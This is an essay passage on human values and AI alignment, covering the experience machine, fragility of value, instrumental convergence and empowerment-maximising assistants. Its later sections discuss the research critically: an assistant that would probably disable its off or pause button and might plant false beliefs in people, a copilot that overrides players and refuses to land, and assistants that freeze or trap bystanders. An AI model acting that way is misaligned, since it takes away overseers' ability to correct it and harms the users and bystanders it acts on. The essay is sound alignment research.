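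A different method gives a similar picture. Arrieta Zefferino, in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, had participants make choices for other people whose beliefs might be false. Only 22% treated a person's welfare as depending entirely on what that person believed, while 42% treated it as independent of beliefs and 29% cared about both. So people disagree about how much reality matters to welfare, but most give it some weight.

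### Which of the motives need the real thing?

Entering the machine means giving up friends, work and control over events all at once, so we can't tell from a person's refusal which of these they wanted to keep.

The most useful evidence on relatedness comes from two online surveys by Weijers. In both, the machine offered improved copies of a participant's favourite people. In the second, the participant's real family and friends had also gone into their own machines, and the participant could never contact them again. That raised acceptance from 42% to 68%. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, concludes that people matter more to us than reality does. But if participants had wanted only the feeling of company, the copies would have been enough in the first survey. About a quarter of participants seem to have wanted to stay with the actual people, though some of those may have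 been worried about how their families would cope.

In both surveys, however, participants who described their own relationships as supportive were more willing to enter the machine, even though we might expect them to have the most to lose. Weijers tested many personal characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so this could easily be chance.

The evidence on autonomy is weaker. In an early version of the question about Boris, people in the machine still made their own decisions, and 60% of students recommended the machine. The next year Weijers changed the wording so that people in it only felt as if they were making decisions, and 55% recommended it. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Perhaps the students didn't mind whether the autonomy was real, or perhaps they overlooked one phrase in a long story.

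Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. Someone who takes a pill for pleasure can still see their friends and get better at the piano, so the result fits the idea that people want to keep doing real things. But a pill is also more familiar than a tank, and that alone could explain the result. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points out that people already find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But Second Life users can meet real people there and learn to build things those people use, so they may be getting real company and skill rather than just the feeling of them.

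### What is left of the value claim

The selection claim could be true even if every argument about the experience machine succeeds, because what people want now doesn't settle why their ancestors evolved to want it. The tracking claim could also be true, since a pianist's satisfaction might rise and fall exactly with real improvements in skill even if the pianist wanted only to play beautifully.

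The value claim has weaker support. It doesn't follow from the selection claim, and people's reluctance to enter the machine doesn't establish it either. Someone who wants real friends instead of simulated ones wants the friends themselves, which is different from wanting whatever they make possible. Playing the piano well is also different from having the ability and not using it. People who stay in reality for their friends or their music are choosing the things that relatedness and competence are directed at, and the general capability they keep may be incidental.

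A more modest version is easier to defend. Many people probably value options and abilities for their own sake, alongside knowledge, achievement and love, and Sen gives a reason to think they are right to do so. But if capability is only one of several things people ultimately value, they could reasonably give up some of it for the others, and the woman who enters a convent need not be mistaken about what she wants.

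## Would a simple origin make human values less fragile?

If capability is only one of the things people value, a future with plenty of it could still lack something they care about. In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that leaving out a single value might be enough to ruin the future. His example was a mind with almost every human value except boredom, the desire not to keep doing the same thing. Such a mind might find the best possible experience and replay it forever, everywhere it could reach. It would have what it wanted, but most people would think almost everything worthwhile had been lost.

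This is the fragility of value thesis. Yudkowsky gave two more examples. In one, a mind is content to feel that it has found love or made a discovery when it has done neither, like someone in Nozick's experience machine. In the other, a mind makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky thought only that several omissions would be this bad, not that every one would.

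Simple values can still be fragile. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 on each of ten things that matter. If the future's worth is the sum of the scores, losing one of the ten lowers it by at most one point out of ten, but if its worth is the product, a single zero makes the whole future worthless. A product of three scores is simpler than a sum of a hundred, and much easier to ruin. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay similarly pointed out that removing one of a tower's four large beams does more damage than removing one of 25 small ones, because each large beam carries more of the weight.

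Human values could still be fragile even if they turned out to be simple. Sotala's 2020 comment questioned both their complexity and their fragility, and the two need separate arguments.

### Is the loop terrible because it is dangerous?

If the loop seems terrible only because, as Sotala suggested, it would leave a mind unable to avoid catastrophes, then boredom is not a separate human value. A mind that cared about preserving its own abilities would stay out of the loop even without boredom.

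We can test this by making the loop safe. Suppose reliable machines watch for asteroids, carry out repairs and wake the mind whenever it has a decision to make. The mind can leave the loop whenever it likes, so it has lost no power. If the loop were terrible because of the danger, this version should seem fine. Most people would probably still think it a dreadful waste, though one of Yudkowsky's readers did not accept that endless repetition would be bad.

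Sotala could reply that the aversion is a proxy, and that it persists in the safe loop just as people still like sweetness when it comes from saccharin. That would preserve the selection claim but concede Yudkowsky's main point, because a mind that cared only about its abilities would have no objection to the safe loop. The mind would need the aversion itself to avoid the loop.

Turner, writing as TurnTrout, had allowed for this when he wondered whether only the selection pressures were simple. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay had already argued over the same question, using the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose method of judging positions had about 8,000 parts. One reader pointed out that a programmer who knew the aim was to win at chess could discard all the parts and work out new ones, and suggested that human values are replaceable details of the same kind. Another asked what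 would happen if Deep Blue had feelings and loved those parts for their own sake. Replacing them would then be a disaster for Deep Blue, even if it won more games afterwards.

The second reader has the better argument. Even predicting human values would require knowing more than what selection favoured. In the simulations by Singh and colleagues, the same measure of fitness favoured a reward for opening boxes in one world and a reward for variety in another, because the agents' limitations and surroundings differed. A simple pressure can therefore lead to a long list of motives if it acts on creatures with many limitations.

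### Catastrophes for one goal and for almost any goal

Turner gives a different reason to think that human prospects are less fragile than the boredom example implies. Turner's post distinguishes catastrophes for one particular set of values from "objective" catastrophes, which reduce attainable utility for agents with almost any goal. If an agent sees value only in a universe where nobody has ever tied a shoe, a single tied shoe is a catastrophe for that agent but doesn't matter to anyone else. An asteroid strike is bad for nearly all agents, whether they want to write novels or build red cubes, although one commenter noted that it would suit an agent whose only goal was to prevent torture.

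Turner thinks most human catastrophes are objective. People have many sources of value, and much of what they care about adds up across places and times, so a disaster in one place doesn't stop them from improving another. They also rarely have goals that a single past event could spoil forever, like the one about shoes. Turner even counts as objective a trauma that affected only humans and left them unable to get what they want. Because it would also make them worse at building red cubes, it would have damaged their abilities rather than exposed a peculiar weakness in their values. He argues that people can build a better future as long as they have energy, time and competence.

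This is a reasonable argument about human capability, but it depends on people still being in control and still having their values. The mind in Yudkowsky's example may have plenty of energy and competence but no wish to use them for anything new. It also doesn't help much that value adds up across places. A prosperous region can make up for a ruined one, but boredom would be missing from every region, so all of them would contain the same loop.

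How much a missing value matters also depends on how hard a mind pursues its other values. In a review of a book on AI risk by Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that if a very powerful agent optimised the long-term future as hard as it could for slightly wrong values, the result would be roughly worthless to humans. But motives that mainly rule out certain actions may tolerate more error. Similarly, a computer needs a less exact model of a cat to recognise cats in photographs than to produce the most cat-like image possible.

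The same goes for boredom. Two friends with slightly different ideas of what counts as repetitive can still enjoy a holiday together, but such a difference would matter much more if a mind filled whole galaxies with what it considered variety. Yudkowsky imagined aliens who stay interested as long as the pixels in a video game are a slightly different shade each time. By human standards, most of their civilisation would be doing the same thing over and over.

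People also differ in how much novelty they want. The economist Robin Hanson objected to Yudkowsky that many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and want a new car mainly as a sign of status. Another reader contrasted people who can play the racing game *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who always need the newest *Final Fantasy*. If any small error about boredom were fatal, each group would have reason to fear a future designed by the other. Carlsmith thinks people who argue for fragility should address this implication, but adds that AI systems are likely to differ from humans much more than humans differ from each other.

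Yudkowsky now relies less on the example. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says the book doesn't argue hard for the old thesis because, with current technology, "we're not likely to get that kind of close miss". He expects AI systems to end up with values much further from ours than a list of human values with one item missing.

### How long should a capable agent explore?

Tim Tyler, another of Yudkowsky's readers, argued for something close to the claim that every capable mind would develop boredom for itself. If so, nobody would need to worry about leaving it out. An agent that searches efficiently through a large space of possibilities will avoid returning to the same region, and Tyler thought boredom amounts to this in practice. He therefore called boredom a universal instrumental value, useful for almost any goal. On this view, the mind in the loop avoids boredom only because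 the example gives it nothing left to search. Tyler also noted that people mostly don't tire of food or sex, as one would expect if boredom depended on the task and not on some fixed limit to repetition.

Yudkowsky answered that every ideal decision-maker does face a choice between exploring new options and exploiting the best one found so far. But he said the ideal solution leads to a future that humans would find boring and worthless. Tyler complained that Yudkowsky gave little argument for this, but some arithmetic shows when it is true.

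Suppose an agent has ten options and lives for a million steps. Each option's average payoff never changes, but individual payoffs vary randomly, so the agent tries every option 100 times. This takes 1,000 steps, or 0.1% of its life. It then repeats the option with the highest average for the remaining 999,000 steps. If individual payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 has a standard error of 0.1. An option that is better than the rest by half a point will almost certainly have the highest average in these trials, so the agent has very little to gain from looking further.

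In a changing world, an agent may have reason to keep exploring. Suppose the best of ten options gives a reward of 1, the ten average 0.5, and the rewards are shuffled among the options at random every 10,000 steps. An agent that sticks with its first choice will average about 0.5 in the long run. An agent that repeats its 1,000-step survey after each shuffle will average 0.95, and will keep spending 10% of its time exploring. If the rewards were shuffled at every step, exploring would be useless, because the results would be out of date before the agent could use them.

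The size of the world matters less than one might expect. Suppose there are more options than the agent could ever try. Each gives a fixed reward between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and a single try reveals it. The best of n options then gives an average reward of n/(n + 1), as with the exits from a fork. If the agent has to decide in advance how many options to try, it does best over a life of a million steps by trying about 1,414, which takes 0.14% of its life. The best option it finds gives an average reward of more than 0.999.

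The agent should search for much longer if payoffs have no upper limit. Suppose the value of its best find keeps growing with the square root of the number of options it has tried. If T is the length of its life, it should choose n to make

(T − n) · √n

as large as possible. The answer is n = T/3, so it should explore for a third of its life, however long that is.

Tyler was therefore right that a capable agent may have good reason to explore for a very long time. But in both of the very large worlds, the agent eventually stops exploring and repeats one thing until it dies. Only in the changing world does it have a reason to explore forever, and even there it spends 90% of its time on whatever is currently best. It avoids repetition only when something else is likely to be more rewarding, but a person can tire of the best restaurant in town even knowing that the others are worse.

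### Finding things out without curiosity

Curiosity raises the same question. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares says people confuse the behaviour that helps a mind understand the world, the drive that evolution used to produce this behaviour in humans, and curiosity as something people enjoy for its own sake. An effective AI system would need the behaviour, but it wouldn't necessarily have the drive or enjoy discovery. Similarly, in Soares's example, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid trucks, since it can't deliver the coffee if one hits it, but it need not fear death.

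*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains how a mind could manage without curiosity. It could estimate the value of information, much as Agrawal and colleagues think people do when they get bored. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it could learn from experience which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating. This is their reply to the objection that nobody can calculate the value of digging up an odd-looking patch of ground, which a curious person might do for no particular reason and find treasure. The mind might always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, but check discoloured soil only when doing so took little effort. They add that human curiosity is not especially well directed. For a long time people were satisfied that Thor caused lightning, and many students today are bored by the mathematics that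 actually explains it.

In their example, a mind without boredom wants only to eat delicious cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to do it in. It might use up one galaxy trying every plausible recipe once, until further improvements became negligible. It would then turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found. Exploring would take a billionth of its resources, a smaller share than in the worlds with fixed options. The mind could know that humans would find this dull and still have no reason to change.

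A commenter on Soares's post asked how a mind would become capable enough to make such calculations. A superintelligence could arrive at curious behaviour by planning, but a learner that isn't yet intelligent may need a built-in drive to improve its abilities. The simulated forager supports this objection. If it had used its faulty model to calculate the value of searching the corridors it had neglected, it would have got zero.

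Another commenter listed the conditions under which curiosity benefits an animal. Its surroundings have to be new enough that it can't inherit everything it needs to know, but not so chaotic that learning is pointless. The animal must also be able to act on what it learns, remember it, and live long enough for the learning to be worth the effort. This would explain why young animals are more curious than old ones and why plants are not curious. Play may have similar limits. A kitten has to practise pouncing because nobody can copy an adult cat's skills into its brain, whereas a factory could give every robot cat the same trained program. A large group of robots that pooled their experience might not need curious members either. Each robot could keep testing one idea until the idea worked or the robot broke down, and all of them would learn from the result.

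Curiosity and boredom may therefore be common among creatures with short lives, separate brains and poor models of the world, but not among capable minds in general. Yudkowsky's estimates are similar. He thought an intelligent species that evolved elsewhere would be likely to feel something like pleasure and pain, moderately likely to feel something like human boredom, and unlikely to have a sense of humour. He thought humanlike boredom was unlikely in an AI system that had made itself intelligent by rewriting its own code.

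### Useful to have, and likely to pursue

Tyler's argument is a special case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known version lists survival, resources and better technology among these means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's statement moves from the claim that having certain things would help agents achieve many different goals to the claim that many agents will in fact pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Thorstad's main concern is an even stronger claim, that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

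Information is also useful for almost any goal, yet an agent may have no reason to seek more of it. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, so improving its mind first would delay the delivery.

Gallow asks what an agent with randomly chosen desires would probably do, and finds that it would be biased against leaving things to chance. Suppose the agent has to choose between two acts with certain results and a gamble over a hundred equally likely results. The gamble's value is an average of a hundred random desires, so it will nearly always be close to the middle of the range. The gamble is best only when both certain results are below the middle, which happens about a quarter of the time. Each of the certain acts is best about three-eighths of the time. Trying something unfamiliar can be a gamble of this kind.

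A second bias favours acts that allow more choices later. Suppose the agent sees a different prize on each of ten days and can take only one. If its desires for the prizes are independent and equally spread, the first prize has a one-in-ten chance of being its favourite, so it will wait with probability 0.9. The agent already knows what all the prizes are, so it is waiting for the one it wants and has nothing to learn. The example therefore doesn't clearly support the idea that minds converge on keeping their options open. Keeping options open can also conflict with staying alive. In another of Gallow's examples, most agents with random desires would play a round of Russian roulette, because surviving it leads to another choice while the safe option ends the game.

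Turner and his colleagues proved related theorems about power in 2021. Roughly, if state A offers every option that state B does and more, then shuffling the values assigned to states will make A more powerful than B at least as often as it makes B more powerful than A. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He also describes Dreamland, a place an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move freely among a huge number of states, in each of which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. By the logic of the theorems, most agents should tend to go there because it has so many states. If they would, people could keep dangerous AI systems from doing harm by telling them about Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because the states inside are so alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will choose.

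Dreamland raises the same difficulty as Yudkowsky's aliens and their pixels. Whether a life is varied, or a place is full of options, depends on which differences matter to the agent. Two minds could both avoid repetition, one by moving between sciences and the other by moving between shades of grey. Even if every capable mind converged on some form of boredom, it might not produce a future humans would like.

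### Would people keep motives they no longer needed?

Suppose technology guaranteed that people would keep all their abilities, and also let them remove boredom or curiosity from their own minds. Whether they did so would directly test the claim that people ultimately want capability. If the claim is true, they would have no reason to keep a motive that no longer contributed to capability.

Gallow finds that agents with random desires are somewhat biased towards keeping them. Imagine an agent that can either keep its desires and then choose between two outcomes, or change its desires so that it will certainly pick the first. It may also care about the change itself, so it has three possible futures to compare. If its desires for the three are drawn independently from the same distribution, each future is equally likely to be its favourite. It keeps its desires in two of them, so it will keep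 them with probability 2/3.

People would be glad to lose some of their desires, even though those desires aren't random. Several of Yudkowsky's readers wanted to lose the hatred of outsiders. One would give up falling in love but keep affection and intimacy. Another saw the taste for salt and sugar as a historical accident and was willing to swap it for something more interesting. All of these motives probably evolved, so their origin can't explain which ones the readers would keep. They seem to have judged each motive by how well it fitted with the other things they cared about.

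The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that an AI system that started out with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation. That makes sense if the system values curiosity only as a means. Yudkowsky and Soares explain elsewhere in the same piece why it would not make sense if the system valued curiosity for its own sake. They imagine a pill that would make you care only about making titanium cubes. You would be glad afterwards that you had taken it, but that is no reason to take it now. Someone who loves finding things out could refuse a pill that removed their curiosity for the same reason, even if it made them better at getting everything else they wanted.

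Boredom is harder to defend because it is unpleasant. One LessWrong writer has modelled the problem with an agent whose feelings depend on its options:

feeling = V(t + 1) − V(t) + c

V(t) measures how many futures the agent can still reach at time t. Gaining options feels good, losing them feels bad, and a constant c is added to that feeling. When V stops changing, only c is left. If c is negative, the agent feels bad whenever nothing is improving, which may drive it to give up some options temporarily to find a way to more. An agent with a positive c would be blissful in the same position. The writer objects to making c positive because it would improve how the agent felt without improving its situation.

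But once technology guarantees everyone's abilities, V can't rise any further, and a negative c makes people suffer with no benefit. The writer was replying to someone who had proposed, for roughly this reason, editing out boredom once progress had slowed so much that the remaining gains were no longer worth the discomfort. People could instead fill the world with interesting things, which would work for as long as they could keep finding new ones.

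They could also remove the discomfort and keep the preference for variety. Plenty of people would rather read a new book than reread an old one, yet aren't miserable in a waiting room. Even Yudkowsky would allow some editing. He has described a small, unreasonable fear that if he ever fully understood how intelligence works, all thinking would seem like the same thing over and over. He suggests that a mind that could edit itself might exempt that kind of repetition from boredom, just as people don't get bored with breathing.

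The danger is that the preference may depend on the discomfort. A woman who no longer minds repetition might gradually stop looking for anything new without feeling that anything was wrong. If she then considered removing her curiosity too, she might see less reason to keep it than she would have at the start. A series of small edits, each seeming reasonable at the time, could lead her to a life she would originally have refused.

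A survey could provide some evidence long before any such technology exists. Researchers could ask people to imagine being offered a pill that removes boredom, or one that removes curiosity, and tell half of them that machines will preserve all their abilities either way. To check for status quo bias, researchers could ask other participants to imagine that they took the pill years ago and can now reverse its effects, as De Brigard did with the experience machine. If people want these motives only to preserve their abilities, many more should accept the pill when those abilities are guaranteed. Concern for ability would not explain why someone who believed the guarantee still refused.

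## What should a system that learns human values infer from these motives?

Someone who refused a pill that removed curiosity, even with all their abilities guaranteed, would suggest by refusing that they value curiosity for more than the abilities it supports. Machines that learn human values rarely observe such a clear choice, and mostly have to infer values from everyday behaviour, such as what people practise, buy or click on. If the wish for competence evolved as a heuristic for preserving general capability, a machine could interpret that behaviour in at least three ways. People might want the feeling of getting better, the skill itself, or general capability. A machine that inferred the wrong goal could be very effective at helping people get something they don't want.

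### Working backwards from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program starts from behaviour and works out which reward would explain it. Since people make mistakes, the program usually assumes that they choose better options more often, but not always:

P(a | R) = e^(β·V_R(a)) / Σ_b e^(β·V_R(b))

P(a | R) is the probability that a person with values R chooses option a. V_R(a) is how good that option is by those values, and the sum covers every available option b. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option by those values. When β is 0, they choose at random, and when it is large, they almost never make a mistake. The program has several candidates for R, and after each choice it gives more weight to those that made the choice likely.

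Several candidate values often explain a person's behaviour equally well. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, mention this ambiguity as one reason to look for another method. A man who practises the piano every evening might value the feeling of improving, or he might value being able to play. As long as practice gives him both, the two explanations predict the same behaviour, so observing more evenings of practice won't favour either.

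To tell them apart, the machine needs a situation in which he can have one without the other. Imagine an app that praises his playing however badly he plays, and teaches him nothing. As an illustration, say he would start using it with probability 0.9 if he values the feeling and 0.1 if he values the ability. If the machine began by thinking the two equally likely, seeing him take up the app would raise its belief that he values the feeling to

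0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

The same choice is weaker evidence if he chooses carelessly. Halving β would change the two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, and the machine should then be only 75% confident.

A bigger problem is that he may think the app works. A man who values ability and believes the praise will also use the app with probability 0.9, so the machine's belief should stay at 50% after it sees his choice. If half of the people who value ability would believe the praise, their average probability of using the app is 0.5, and the machine should be about 64% confident. So only an informed choice is good evidence about which of the two he values.

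But telling him could also spoil the test. Once he knows that the app praises everyone, its praise may no longer make him feel that he is improving, so he might refuse the app even though that feeling was all he wanted. The system could avoid this by asking whether he would use the app if he were going to forget that it flatters people. In Nozick's experience machine, people likewise know what they are choosing but will later believe that it is real.

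Refusing the app would not show that he wants general capability either, because he may simply want to play. The machine could ask what he would do if a pill kept his technique perfect without practice. If he wanted only the ability, he could take the pill and stop playing, whereas someone who loved playing would still play the piano every evening.

A machine also can't separate values from mistakes by observing behaviour unless it assumes something about how people go wrong. A pianist who keeps hitting wrong notes could be playing badly or hitting them on purpose, and we dismiss the second explanation only because we already know a lot about pianists. The people who gave up money to make their own guesses about coloured shapes are harder to interpret. They might have valued control or misjudged their chances. Their estimates of how well they had delegated were quite accurate, which favours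 the first explanation, but a machine that saw only their choices wouldn't have that evidence.

### Cannell's argument for skipping values

Jacob Cannell, who traces the desire for status to a desire for control, argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) that an AI can be safe without knowing precisely what people value, as long as it works to empower them.

A brain's fastest rhythms run at about 100 cycles a second, so someone who has a child at 32 has already lived through about 100 billion cycles. No brain could plan its whole life around an event that far off. Cannell thinks evolution therefore gave people motives that approximate empowerment, and that these explain most of our desire for knowledge, status and fun. Sexual attraction, love and altruism are exceptions.

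Cannell then relies on three premises about machines. The first is that agents with very different goals will all seek empowerment if they plan far enough ahead. The second is that approximations of empowerment will be useful for building advanced AI. The third is that an advanced AI will have a model of the world that includes both itself and other agents. Cannell concludes that, if all three are true, a selfish AI and an altruistic one would differ mainly in whose empowerment they maximised. One commenter asked why that had to follow, since the premises could all be true and the conclusion still false.

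Cannell argues that empowering people would also be good for them, because the best long-term plans for nearly all reasonable goals begin with gaining health, knowledge and resources. On this view, a machine that empowers you is already doing what your long-term values require, whatever they are.

Another commenter pointed out that the claim about evolution has two readings. People might be born wanting empowerment and learn that status brings it, or they might be born wanting status because status tended to empower their ancestors. On the second reading, which the commenter found more plausible, people really do want status and fun, and a machine that aimed to empower them would be aiming at something else. Cannell replied that evolution had produced various approximations of empowerment, and that people act as if they were maximising it. But that reply supports at most the selection and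 tracking claims, and the proposal needs something closer to the value claim.

The same commenter's objection about what empowerment leaves out seems to me the most serious. Cannell says that the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to change as humanity develops, so it would be risky to build them into a machine. The commenter answered that those values also determine what people eventually do with their power. A civilisation would need much the same resources whether it used a galaxy for friendships, mindless pleasure or making paperclips. Cannell himself counts love as an exception, and it is the last value many people would give up.

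Charlie Steiner, another commenter, compared the proposal to rivers that all flow into one ocean, where nobody can tell which river the water came from. He expected a machine that maximised a person's power to discourage them from using it up and, if possible, persuade them to want power for its own sake, so that a kind person and a sadist would end up as the same power-seeker. Cannell replied that the machine would have no reason to change anyone's long-term goals, though it might make them more patient.

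An agent that is too patient can put off spending forever. Suppose a woman's savings grow by 5% a year, and she values a pound spent next year at 99% of a pound spent today. If she waits, each pound will be worth about £1.04 to her. The same is true every year, so she never spends anything. If she valued next year's pound at only 95%, waiting would be worth slightly less than £1, and she could enjoy her money now. Cannell suggests giving the machine human levels of impatience, but accepts that too much impatience would break the link between empowerment and other goals, which is why the title includes the word "almost". Cannell would let a machine learn people's short-term values and use empowerment only for the long term.

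Cannell also concedes that altruistic and selfish machines would look alike at first, because both would start by trying to gain power. This is a serious drawback in a safety proposal, since people might not find out which kind they had built until the machine was too powerful to correct.

### Helpers that do not know the goal

Simple versions of the idea work. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) put a simulated person on a grid, surrounded by blocks the person could not move. A helper could move the blocks but did not know where the person wanted to go. One type of helper guessed the goal from the person's movements, and another maximised the person's empowerment. Each type had 100 trials, and the step counts below cover only the successful trials.

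| Helper | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the real one | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

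Inferring the person's goal was faster than empowering the person, and just as reliable, when the helper had a short list of possible goals that included the right one. Otherwise, the helper sometimes put a block on the person's real goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the helper no new evidence, so neither of them moved again. The empowering helper avoided this because it didn't act on a guess about the goal.

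Du and colleagues also tested 20 human players on *Lunar Lander*, a difficult game in which players use thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could override the players' controls but did not have the flags' locations. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that also received a small reward for empowering them. They agreed more strongly that the second copilot made parts of the game easier. They also reported having more control with it, but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. Calculating true empowerment would have taken too long, so the program instead simulated ten random continuations from each position and measured how widely the craft's final positions varied.

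That shortcut works poorly in more complicated settings. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues instead trained a neural network to estimate how much a person's actions affect what happens later, given how that person actually behaves. They tested it in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, with simulated human partners. In a cramped kitchen, their helper scored 91, compared with 39 for a helper that inferred the person's reward and 5 for the method used by Du and colleagues. But a helper that acted at random scored 69 there and did about as well as the reward-inferring helper in the other two kitchens, so the experiment doesn't show that empowerment would beat a good system for inferring goals.

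Myers and colleagues also proved a connection between empowerment and reward:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

E is the person's empowerment over time, J is the average reward they obtain across many possible goals, e is about 2.72, and β is, as before, how reliably they choose well. High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain level of average reward. The proof assumes that the person looks far ahead, that they could eventually reach any state, and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Human goals are not spread evenly. A pianist, for example, cares a great deal about a few ways of playing a sonata and not at all about the millions of wrong ways. We can also infer little about the reward a person would obtain for their own goal from a guarantee about the average goal.

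Franzmeyer and colleagues used a simpler measure of choice, based on the variety of states another agent (the leader) can reach. In one game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to pick it. A helper that maximised the leader's choice eventually did about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, helpers that maximised choice protected the leader better than helpers trained on its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this was because the choice measure gave feedback at every step, while the reward changed only when someone caught the leader.

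The measure of choice in these two games was how unpredictable the leader's next move was. This was much quicker to calculate, but it could give wrong results for people. A woman who knows exactly what she wants is very predictable, so by this measure she has almost no choice.

### Blocking the way and refusing to land

In another of their tests, the leader's apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor. A helper that looked only a few moves ahead blocked the entrance, because the corridor offered few places to go and so, by the helper's measure, the leader was better off in the open. Helpers that looked further ahead kept clear, presumably because a leader with enough moves can enter the corridor and come out again, so blocking it would reduce the number of places the leader could reach.

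The *Lunar Lander* copilot had what looks like a similar problem. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because landing would have ended the craft's freedom to move in many directions. Cannell replied that this happens because the game is so short, and that landing safely would be the empowering plan if fuel were limited and the pilot had years of work to do after landing.

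That answer works when waiting uses up options, as it does when a spacecraft burns fuel, but many commitments aren't like that. The woman who could follow nine careers has a power of 0.9 before she enters the convent and 0.5 afterwards. A helper that added up her power over the years would always prefer her to decide next year, and when next year came it would prefer the year after. Planning further ahead would strengthen this preference, because the helper would count more years of lost options. Myers and colleagues raise the same concern about parents. A family with a small child has fewer places to go on holiday, but nobody should want a machine that stops people from having children.

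The hardest case in the forum discussion was raised by a commenter, JenniferRM, who asked what the machine would do if someone decided, after centuries of good life, that they wanted to die. Cannell said it would oppose this, and thought any well-designed AI would too, because people who want to die are usually suffering and would prefer to have the suffering removed. Another reader noted that euthanasia is legal in several countries. Even if Cannell is right about most cases, the machine would be opposing the death for the wrong reason, because it would object to the loss of options whether or not the person was suffering.

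A better measure could solve part of the problem. If a woman's helper will never let her take vows, she lacks the option of becoming a nun from the start, and a helper that takes this into account has a reason to let her commit. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents a measure with this property. In the paper's analysis, a robot would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible but would eventually obey, because otherwise the person would never have had the choice. In a simple case where people give the wrong command 10% of the time, it would ask twice.

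### Options that people can use

A machine could also give people a huge number of useless options. One of Cannell's readers imagined a machine that forces someone to sit in front of a box, encrypts whatever they do, and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person's empowerment is enormous because every action leads to a different future, but they have no idea what any action will do.

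A panel of eight unlabelled buttons, each leading to a different outcome, has the same flaw. It gives its user as much empowerment as a labelled panel would, but the user can't choose well without knowing which button leads to which outcome.

Heitzig and Potham avoid this by measuring how many goals people could actually achieve, given what they know and how often they make mistakes:

W = log₂ Σ_g V(g)^ζ

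V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they had that goal, and the sum covers all their possible goals. ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so the measure favours reliable options. If ζ is 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power, while someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, has log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

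The measure also discourages a robot from overwhelming people. If someone picks from a menu with reliability β, the best number of options is

k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β at 3 and ζ at 2, that is about 19 options. The person would pick the one they wanted about 53% of the time, so most designers would probably choose a higher ζ. Ordinary empowerment would favour adding more and more options.

In a small simulation, Heitzig and Potham's robot shared a grid with a person stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without ever guessing where the person wanted to go. But a robot that followed this measure might do things people would dislike. It might withhold options people could use to harm themselves, or give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them cooperate. It would probably disable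 a button that destroyed it, since a destroyed robot can't help anyone, and might even disable its pause button. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether all these effects are undesirable. The false beliefs seem especially dangerous to me, because people could no longer make the informed choices that would reveal what they value.

### Empowering one person at another's expense

All of these helpers assist one person at a time, but most real assistants will work among people they aren't serving. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander to a small grid and measures how the assistant affects the bystander's empowerment in 400 generated layouts, 100 for each set of abilities the assistant could have. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

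| What the assistant could do | Assistant maximised the user's empowerment | Assistant inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

No assistant had any reason to harm the bystander. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on top of it. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the empowerment calculation already allowed for a bystander who moved at random.

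The choice of objective made little difference when the assistant was weak but a large difference when it was powerful. Maximising empowerment was safer for the bystander, but still harmed them in more than a quarter of layouts. The experiment used a horizon of only three steps on a grid of 25 squares, so we can learn little about offices or hospitals from the percentages themselves.

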